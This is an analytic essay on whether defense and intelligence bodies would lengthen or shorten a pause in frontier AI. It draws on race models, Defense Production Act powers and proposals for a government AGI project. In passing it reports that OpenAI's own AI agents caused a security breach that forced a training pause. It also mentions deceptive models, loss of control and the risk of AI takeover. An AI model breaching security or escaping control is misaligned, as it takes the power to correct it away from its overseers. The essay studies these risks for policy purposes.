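# Do National Security Establishments Speed Up or Restrain Frontier AI?

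## What limits the length of a pause, and who the security establishment is

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work. The leading ones are American, and their closest foreign competitors are Chinese. Some researchers, and lately the heads of these companies, think developers may need to stop or slow down for weeks, months or longer because methods for controlling AI systems may not keep up with the systems. The national security establishment, which consists of defense departments, intelligence agencies, security councils, export-control offices and official advisory commissions, has come to treat AI as a matter of state power. People who want a pause disagree about whether the establishment's involvement would help or hurt them.

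The case for pausing late, close to very powerful AI, is that researchers could do more with the time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone and so gave researchers little to study. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and thinks that current models show plenty of failures worth studying. Amodei also thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making a system's aims and conduct match what its developers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. AI now does a growing part of the work of building the next AI, which makes the risk more pressing. It also makes late months more useful, since AI systems that can do AI research can presumably do some of the safety research too.

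In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Amodei instead asks for pacing, which means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed. But a company that slows down, like one that pauses, gives its competitors time to catch up.

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the companies as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that all slow down but none wants to do so without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. The companies also have financial reasons not to slow down. Martin points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Companies do sometimes pause briefly on their own, but they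 can't expect to hold a pause for long while others keep working. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach by the company's own AI agents in 2026 forced it to pause its model training. OpenAI's stated position, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is that democratic governments, and not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

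### The lead and the share of it spent

A simple relation gives the length of pause that an actor could and would keep up under competition:

feasible pause = lead × share of the lead spent

The lead is the time, in months, that the nearest rival not bound by the pause would need to reach the leader's present capability. The share is the fraction of that time the leader is willing to give up for safety work. The idea is close to what Marsh calls "burn the lead" in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as humans at all cognitive tasks. In Marsh's plan, the US government helps build an American lead of at least a year, then spends it on alignment research that AI systems largely carry out.

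The numbers below are illustrative, and none of them measures the real US lead.

| Who pauses | Lead over nearest unbound rival | Share spent | Feasible pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, acting alone | 2 months | 50% | 1 month |
| Government binding all domestic firms | 8 months | 10% | 0.8 months |
| Government binding all domestic firms | 8 months | 12.5% | 1 month |
| Government binding all domestic firms | 8 months | 50% | 4 months |

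The firm's nearest rival is another domestic firm, two months behind. Once a government binds every domestic firm, the relevant lead is over the nearest foreign developer, which is eight months behind. The government therefore starts with four times as much time. Its pause will still be shorter than the lone firm's if it uses less than 12.5% of its lead, because 12.5% of eight months is one month, which is how long the firm would have paused.

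That break-even share changes with the assumptions. If the foreign rival were only three months behind, the government would have to spend a third of its lead to match the firm. If the firm would have spent only a tenth of its two months, which seems quite possible for a company about to go public, the government would match it by spending 2.5% of an eight-month lead. So whether security agencies would shorten a pause depends partly on how long companies would have paused without them.

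Government involvement can lengthen the lead while shrinking the share, and the dispute is over which effect is larger. The lead can grow because a government has the power to bind all domestic firms, and a civilian regulator with that power would get most of the gain. Security bodies can add to it by denying chips to the foreign rival or guarding secrets.

These bodies may spend only a small share of a lead on safety, because they value the lead for unrelated reasons. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. An official who believes this will see each month of pause as a month of military advantage lost. If AI research is speeding up, each month brings more progress than the last, so using a month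 for safety work becomes more valuable but also gives up more military advantage. However, Marsh notes that a larger lead could let the United States put more of its resources into safety without falling behind, in which case the share might grow along with the lead.

A lead lasts longer if the leader slows down than if it stops. Suppose the leader drops to half speed while the rival advances at the leader's old pace. The leader then loses half a month of lead each month, so a four-month lead lasts eight months. Ordinary safety rules would reduce the lead much less than either a halt or a slowdown of that kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that such rules would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. A country able to train a model ten times bigger than its rival's could still train one about 9.8 times bigger. The size of the lead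 therefore matters for halts and serious slowdowns, but hardly at all for testing requirements that add so little to the cost.

### What the relation leaves out

This estimate of the lead holds only if a rival has to do the work itself. A spy who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, removes most of the lead on that model at once. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier labs. If that is even partly right, the eight months in the example are an overestimate, and a pause makes things worse by giving thieves more time to steal the most advanced model. The risk of theft is a reason to involve security agencies, because they know how to protect secrets, a skill AI companies have had to learn.

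A rival may also react. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. Marsh, who favors government involvement over leaving matters to the companies, still describes the resulting race with China as "pretty terrible". China might conclude that the United States means to build a decisive advantage and impose its will, and might escalate, in the worst case to world war. Short of that, it could put more money and chips into its own program, which would shrink the US lead while the United States was using it to pause. Sabotaging China's data centers would extend the lead but would risk the same escalation.

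Agreements could do the most to lengthen a pause. If the foreign rival also pauses, the lead is measured against the next developer not bound by the agreement, who is perhaps years behind. Marsh considers this kind of agreement much safer than using up a lead by pausing alone, but each side would need to verify that the other was not secretly training models. Marsh proposes a registry of AI chips and a way to retrofit data centers so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. Only governments can conclude such a treaty. Marsh is unsure whether a big American lead would help to get one, since it could make China more willing to negotiate or leave Washington less interested in a deal.

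### The US bodies and their missions

It's easy to speak of "the security establishment" as if it wanted one thing. The American bodies have rather different jobs.

- The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also styles the Department of War, exists to deter and fight wars. It buys AI systems and wants them to be better than an adversary's.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which sits within the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It has reason to want powerful models for its own operations and also to worry about what others could do with them.
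- The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which sensitive goods, advanced AI chips among them, companies may export. Its usual instrument is a refusal or a license with conditions, but it also runs the system that moves defense orders to the front of the queue.
- The White House, with the National Security Council, coordinates the others, and most of the relevant legal powers belong to the president personally. Its recent direction was toward speed: Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, recount that President Trump rescinded the previous administration's basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies and that the White House then published an action plan titled "Winning the Race".
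- Congressional commissions study and recommend. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 called for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI, can't order anyone to do anything, but it can shape what Congress and officials regard as normal.

Technical knowledge is scarce across all of them, if Marsh is right that as of 2025 only a handful of people in the three branches of government understood what was happening in AI.

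### Degrees of involvement, from customer to owner

The lightest form of involvement is a purchase contract, which makes a security agency one customer among many. The agency can negotiate terms or switch suppliers, and the company can refuse. A contract gives the agency no authority over the company's training schedule or competitors, so it adds little to the company's lead. However, a large customer in a hurry may affect how much of that lead the company feels able to use for a pause.

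Priority orders come next, and these are compulsory under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to accept orders that the president deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) explains the two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both. Only a few programs get DX. Under authority delegated by the president, the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments determine which programs qualify, and Commerce administers the system for industrial goods.

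Federal agencies use the priority power routinely. They placed over 2.5 million priority ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, nearly all for military goods and services, according to Russell (2025), *Defense Production Act*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office. The Defense Department's part of that count is a rough estimate. A rated order for computing capacity could put a government AI project ahead of a company's own training run, which would speed up the government's project and perhaps delay the company's. The wording of the priority power doesn't let the president simply tell a company to stop training a model. The power also excludes employment contracts, so the government can't use it to draft researchers.

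Title I also contains a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities, which might cover AI chips or data centers. Presidents have hardly used it since the Cold War. Russell records one allocation order in the seven years to 2024, for protective equipment and other scarce medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Title VII of the same act may be more useful to people who want a pause, because it allows companies to make voluntary agreements with limited protection from antitrust law. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination among AI developers are legally challenging and would need government support, and competition law is an obvious difficulty for rivals who agree to hold back together. In the one recent test in an emergency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up an agreement on medical supplies in 2020. Russell reports that it came too late to have a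 meaningful effect on the pandemic response, in part because of mandatory waiting periods. A pause of a few weeks could easily end before such an agreement was in place.

These powers can also lapse. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. It was next due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its August draft of a stopgap funding bill, and the president was still using the act for energy in October (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). Under that bill,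 an AI order would presumably require a declared national emergency.

A release restriction limits who may use a finished model. It is stronger than a priority order in that it can keep a product off the market. But it leaves the company free to train its next model, and may even free up computers for training that would otherwise have served customers. Whether the restriction slows development depends on how much the company needs the lost revenue and how likely it thinks the government is to block the next model too.

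A government stake makes the state a part-owner of a company. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists precedents outside frontier AI, including an $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that carries rights such as a veto over major decisions. President Trump reportedly discussed stakes in AI firms with the industry, but no details were public as of July 2026. A Senate bill would go much further and require certain AI companies to give 50% of their equity, with voting rights and board seats, to a public wealth fund. Its stated aim is to share the proceeds of AI. Ordinary shares and golden shares could have opposing effects on a pause, because ordinary shares give the state a financial interest in the company's growth, while a golden share could give it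 a veto without that interest.

In a government-led project, the state directs frontier development, whether or not the companies stay private. It might pool the companies' chips and staff and decide what they train and when. Marsh mentions a law explicitly permitting the federal government to consolidate computing power as one possible step, but worries that it would be escalatory.

Nationalization, meaning state ownership of the companies or assets that develop frontier AI, is the strongest form. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so a takeover would need some other legal basis. A government that can already bind every domestic developer has the full eight-month lead in the example, and buying or seizing the companies wouldn't set the foreign rival back any further. Ownership would change who decides how much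 of that lead to use.

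## What models of technology races predict for states and for firms

Economists and political scientists have built models of races in which each side can gain speed by cutting safety. Choosing a safety level in such a model is much like choosing how much of a lead to give up by pausing. The models can't predict how officials or executives would behave, because the modelers choose the numbers. They are mainly useful for working out which assumptions are needed to conclude that states race harder than firms.

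### The first model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) first stated the problem formally. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

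A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival wins safely. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The capability range, μ, determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When μ = 1, a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the bottom of the capability range to the top.

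In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. This is fairly plausible, because companies know how many chips and researchers they have but not how hard AGI is to build. All n teams then face the same choice, so they pick the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

1. The team now beats a best rival that it would have trailed by less than ε. Whatever that rival's capability is, the chance that the team's own lies within ε below it is ε/μ, so its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
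2. If the rival wins, the team expects s(1 − e). If the team itself wins, it expects about s. The difference is se, so the extra chance of winning is worth εse/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases disaster is now more likely by ε. That costs the team ε/n.

In equilibrium no team can gain by changing its safety level alone, so the gain must equal the cost: se/μ = 1/n. Rearranged, this is

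s = μ / (n × e)

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. If μ is larger than n × e, it gives a number above 1, and the teams take every precaution.

### Four firms or two states

With μ = 1, four firms with an enmity of 0.3 choose s = 1/(4 × 0.3), or about 0.83, which leaves a 17% chance of disaster. If governments nationalize the firms and two states race instead, with an enmity of 0.9, the states choose s = 1/(2 × 0.9), or about 0.56, and the chance of disaster rises to 44%. Safety here depends only on the product n × e, which rises from 1.2 to 1.8 because enmity triples while the number of racers only halves.

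Other numbers give the opposite result. If the four firms have an enmity of 0.6, the product is 2.4 and they choose a safety level of only 0.42, so nationalizing them raises safety to 0.56. With the states' enmity at 0.9, nationalization raises safety whenever the firms' enmity is above 0.45. Above 0.5, it does so however hostile the states are, because enmity in the model can't exceed 1 and the product for two states can't exceed 2. If μ is 2, cutting corners adds too little speed to justify the risk, so the four firms at 0.3 and the two states at 0.9 all choose complete safety and ownership makes no difference.

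The comparison also assumes that a firm feels the same enmity toward every rival, which seems wrong for an industry that already competes across borders. Suppose that two of the firms are American and two are Chinese, and that each has an enmity of 0.2 toward its compatriot and 0.9 toward each foreign firm. Using the average enmity of 0.67 in the same derivation gives a safety level of about 0.38, and merging each pair into a national project raises it to 0.56. Merging therefore improves safety as long as enmity toward the foreign rival doesn't change. The argument that nationalization makes things worse also has to assume that governments care more about beating the foreign rival than the companies already do. Some company heads, including Amodei, care about it a lot.

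### Whether states have more enmity than firms

In this model, a team's enmity is what it loses if a rival wins safely, divided by what it loses if there is a disaster. Large stakes alone therefore don't produce high enmity. A state that would lose 50 from a rival's safe win and 500 from a disaster has an enmity of 0.1, even though 50 may be far more than any firm could lose.

Still, there are good reasons to expect a high figure for states. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note that states may already be rivals and that losing may seriously harm a state's security. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. A losing firm can often license the winner's technology, copy it or enter another business, and courts will protect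 its property. A state has no court or market above it and may think its survival is at stake.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state as valuing its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. In the model, states with that goal cut safety to the lowest workable level. But the formula has no term for disaster, so this result follows almost automatically.

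Governments may have lower enmity than firms because they have citizens to lose in a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if a rival won would be about as badly off, as a company, as it would be after a disaster, so its enmity is close to 1. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that firms count only their lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms counted any of the losses to society. Governments presumably count more of these losses than firms do, though some governments may count fewer than others. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, and find that a democracy racing an autocracy also lowers its own safety level in response.

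Losing the race might also be less terrible for a state than it sounds. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would give no state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If so, even a state with a huge AI advantage couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that states' behavior will depend on what their leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

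States also have ways out of a race that firms mostly lack. They can sign treaties or threaten retaliation, up to sabotage of a rival's data centers. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides would keep to the bargain without anyone enforcing it. Two companies that divided up a technology this way would risk breaking competition law.

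### The security dilemma

The model treats enmity as fixed, but a state's actions can increase other states' enmity toward it. This is the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analyzed in a 1978 article. It can trap even two states that want only to be safe, because neither can be sure why the other is arming. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that the dilemma arises especially when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike.

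AI seems to be a hard case because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, its civilian and military applications are often "functionally identical". A government that took over its AI companies to slow them down might therefore look to a rival as if it were starting a weapons program. If the rival's enmity rose in response, the takeover could make the race more dangerous.

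### Knowing how far the rival has got

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can afford precautions and weak ones gamble. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To win, the runner-up would have to set its own safety more than Δ below the leader's, so it could expect at most s − Δ. By letting the leader win it expects s(1 − e). Competing isn't worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

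s = Δ / e

or complete safety, if that comes to more than 1. This is very close to the relation between a lead and a feasible pause. Since the runner-up makes the comparison, it is the runner-up's enmity that limits how careful the leader can be. A government project that frightened its nearest rival would have to be less careful itself.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1.

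| Racers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms, enmity 0.3 | 17% | 58% | 45% |
| Four firms, enmity 0.6 | 58% | 71% | 67% |
| Two states, enmity 0.9 | 44% | 65% | 63% |

In every row, the race is safest when no side knows any side's position, including its own. Knowledge also shrinks the difference between firms and states. The states are 28 percentage points more dangerous than the low-enmity firms when no side knows any position, but only 7 points more dangerous when each side knows its own.

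A government-led project would probably hide its progress, which moves the race from the last column toward the middle one. This changes little for the two states. Secrecy is slightly more dangerous at μ = 1, makes no difference at about 1.44, and is safer above that.

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck can keep the better performer from winning, and a race's "decisiveness" is how reliably it wins. Openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is low, because states that find they are far apart in the race compete less, but openness can be more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because states that find they are close cut corners. Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had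 40 and had learned that the Soviets had four.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and they think races become more decisive toward the end. If so, anyone who plans to pause late would be trying to do it when the race is probably more dangerous.

### Races between states in later models

The model by Abraham and colleagues is simpler. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. A country that holds back while the other accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays when

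(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose the cautious country has a 30% chance of coming first, and first place is worth 60 more than second. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12. If both countries put the risk below 12, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If both put it above 12, they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable. Security officials who expect first place to bring a decisive military advantage will assign a high value to A − B, while those who fear losing control of AI will assign a high value to c. The model doesn't predict which officials would be in charge.

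A country in this model always accelerates if it expects its rival to, because it will bear c either way. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared catastrophe similarly does not affect the comparison between racing and waiting. This is too pessimistic if one side's caution makes disaster less likely, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the winner's own safety level determines the risk.

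Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Caution is easier to sustain when AGI looks far off, provided that steady development yields more in the meantime than racing does. As AGI gets closer, the prize for coming first matters more, so restraint is again hardest when safety researchers would most want it. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

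In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model states that choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which carries none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where C has no upper limit. For two equally capable states, with W = 1 and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that both race if both put C below about 1.6. If both put C between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to pause if the other will and to race if it won't. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the real race is a trust dilemma like the middle case.

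A win is worth W more than a loss and 1 + C more than a catastrophe, so enmity is W/(1 + C). The two thresholds correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10. Two states with an enmity of 0.9 would certainly race. Changing that would require persuading governments that defeat is less bad than they think or that a catastrophe is much worse.

Roussel and colleagues believe governments are already moving this way, and cite scientists' open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Polls and letters are weak evidence about what defense officials think. The model also allows an awkward case in which a country with a big lead is worried enough to pause, and the country behind takes the opportunity to race.

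### Races in which each side can react

In most of the models above, each side chooses once and can't respond to the other. A pause depends on how each side responds to the other's actions, so models that include those responses are probably a better guide.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. They think the model may also fit the United States and China. If each side sees at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they stop before the technology passes a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster. A side that thinks its rival will probably never stop, whatever happens, also keeps racing. At moderate levels of trust, either outcome is possible. Security agencies could push in both directions, because they are best placed to detect that a rival has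 stopped but may also be the least inclined to believe it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let the players slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once AI capability gets ahead of safety. The players only race when the danger is low, only pace themselves when it is high, and might do either in between. Faster safety progress and more patient players both favor pacing. Hiding progress makes pacing harder, because a player can build up a larger lead before the other notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, by contrast, ignorance is safest because racers who don't know where they stand have less reason to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's result deserves more weight on the question of a pause, because each rival needs to know that the other has stopped. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that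 secrecy could get in the way of agreements.

Two further models estimate the effects in months, though these figures come from a scenario, not from measurement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies in one country. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. One company slowing down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. This is a strong argument for an authority that can bind all the firms, though a civilian regulator would be enough. The model leaves out foreign competitors.

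*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a foreign follower that trails the leader by six months. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original gap, because 81% of its progress initially comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and that source runs out as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

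In the same model, some domestic rules that make the leader safer raise the risk to the world while the follower races, because they let the follower catch up late, when the systems are most dangerous. If both countries agree to pause, they can sustain the agreement for about 19 months. Computing power grows during the pause, so a country that cheated could reach the frontier more and more quickly, until the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months.

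### What the results assume

Most of the pessimistic results assume a single race with a single winner. If the race continues after someone reaches AGI, or if coming second is nearly as good as winning, losing is less bad and enmity falls. Abraham and colleagues mention that a follower may profit from the leader's work. If coming second were better than winning, there would be no reason to hurry. However, a loser that keeps developing AI can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's precautions also affect the risk, both states take fewer, because each state's precautions partly benefit its rival.

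The models also generally assume that a disaster hurts everyone, usually equally. A state that expected an accident to hurt its rival more would have less reason to be careful. That expectation may be more plausible for the misuse of AI, say in a cyberattack, than for a loss of control over it.

Nearly all of these models treat a state as one person with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, since a governing party that faces a presidential election every four years may make short-term choices that are bad for the country. Agencies within a government also have different aims. A defense department whose job is to stay ahead of an adversary probably has a higher enmity than a finance or health ministry. Moving decisions about AI to the defense department could then raise the state's effective enmity, even if the rival had not changed.

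## Arguments over whether a government-led project would have more time or less

The race models don't specify how far ahead a government-led project would be or how much its leaders would care about winning. Most people who argue about such a project are trying to estimate these two things. They rely largely on reasoning about how governments, companies and rivals behave, because no government has yet taken over frontier development.

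The best-known case for a project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who self-published the 165-page monograph *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Its chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, forecasts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which wouldn't require nationalization. The chapter is mainly a prediction, but Aschenbrenner also thinks the project is the only sane option, despite doubts about whether the government could run it competently.

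### One project instead of several

Aschenbrenner argues that competition among American companies matters most during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do the AI research and progress becomes very fast. Competition could push every company to race through that period. If the United States wanted to "spend some of our lead" on safety, the companies would have to coordinate, and he argues that merging them would solve that problem.

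However, Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that a merger would reduce domestic racing, but maybe not by a lot. It points out that regulation could achieve much of the same reduction. Teams inside a merged project might still compete, and separate companies sometimes compete to look safer, for instance by publishing safety research.

Aschenbrenner thinks regulation is too slow for an intelligence explosion, in which officials would have to make hard decisions from ambiguous data while the situation changed every week. This is a good argument against relying on years of rule-making, but a weaker one against a regulator with emergency powers. Such a regulator could order every company to stop for three months about as quickly as a project director could, though it would be less likely to know when to give the order.

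A merger might also lengthen the lead, because the project could pool the companies' chips. In Forethought's account, the United States would then reach dangerous levels of capability sooner and could wait there longer. If pooling brought it to that point four months earlier and it used all four months for a longer pause, the next, more dangerous system would arrive on the same date as without the merger. The benefit is that researchers would spend those four months studying very advanced models instead of weaker ones.

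Forethought also lists ways a merger could backfire. The table sorts Forethought's main considerations by whether they affect the lead over China or how much of that lead the United States would spend on safety.

| What a merger might do | Lead over China | Share spent |
|---|---|---|
| Pool chips and speed up US development | Longer | No direct effect |
| Prompt China to merge its own projects | Shorter | No direct effect |
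| Add bureaucracy and reduce innovation | Shorter | No direct effect |
| Provoke China to slow the US, for example by blockading Taiwan | Shorter | No direct effect |
| Make model weights harder to steal, but more tempting | Unclear | No direct effect |
| Remove domestic competitors | No direct effect | Larger |
| Strengthen the political story about beating China | No direct effect | Smaller |

In the earlier example, a government that bound all domestic firms had an eight-month lead and might spend half of it on a pause. Even if a merger lengthened the lead to 12 months, a project that spent less than a third of it would pause for less time. A fall from half to just under a third isn't large for a project whose founders had promised to win.

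Forethought finds a merger's overall effect on racing with China unclear, but its best guess is that racing would intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal model weights. It tentatively opposes a merger, mainly because of the power it would concentrate. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for a longer pause, but would first need to show that a merger lengthens the pause. Forethought doesn't expect a merger to significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

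### Theft and sabotage

Aschenbrenner thinks the need for security is almost enough by itself to justify a government project. He argues that no private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, so the project would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and government protection for its data centers. To show why security matters for a pause, Situational Awareness describes a scenario in which officials consider delaying the next training run by three months because some alignment measurements look worrying, then learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

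*America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the security consultancy Gladstone AI, warns of sabotage as well as theft. It examines weaknesses in chip and software supply chains, energy supplies, buildings and staffing. A project couldn't replace suspect hardware or re-vet its staff in a few weeks, so it would have to fix most of these weaknesses before a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state without government help.

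However, the government could provide that help to several companies, or require them to meet high standards, without merging them. Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from but would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. It also thinks a merger is more likely to keep weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the most skill and the most reason to steal them. Because the lead is measured against China, better security might do less to lengthen a pause than to improve public safety in general.

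Katzke and Futerman argue that even excellent security leaves a dilemma, because China can keep pace if it can spy on the project and may use force if it can't. Moving the work to a few heavily guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy in one attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a theory of deterrence through sabotage called "mutual assured AI malfunction". In Hastings-Woodhouse's summary, states would respond to a rival's bid for dominance with espionage and cyberattacks, and would escalate if these failed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by Barnett and Scher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a similar situation and notes that the threat of sabotage alone could keep AI development slow. The threat could therefore provide more time without a treaty or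 much trust.

Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be stable. Security would have to be good enough to stop terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. A project as secure as Aschenbrenner wants would upset that balance. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high, as they do for a US national project. A successful attack would halt the project, but it might spend much of that time repairing data centers instead of studying safety.

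### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence are true, a race would be extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

Superintelligence would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it could defeat that power's ability to retaliate. A rival that understood this would see a US project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centers or chip plants before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack. The rival might not understand the stakes, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might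 stay secret, but its construction and power use would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear-armed state going to war with another over apparently harmless research. Still, the three authors think a rival might risk war if another state's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A visible pause at that point could give the rival a reason to hold back.

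Katzke and Futerman's argument is also weak when applied to officials with more moderate beliefs. They acknowledge that the dominant US view in late 2024 was only that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China. An official who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage has a reason to hurry and much less reason to fear a preventive attack.

The argument about losing control is similar. Superintelligence would probably be decisive only if AI improved extremely quickly, since otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or interfere. That speed would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI. Anyone who accepts the military argument for racing should therefore expect a higher risk of losing control than they otherwise would. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how high the risk is.

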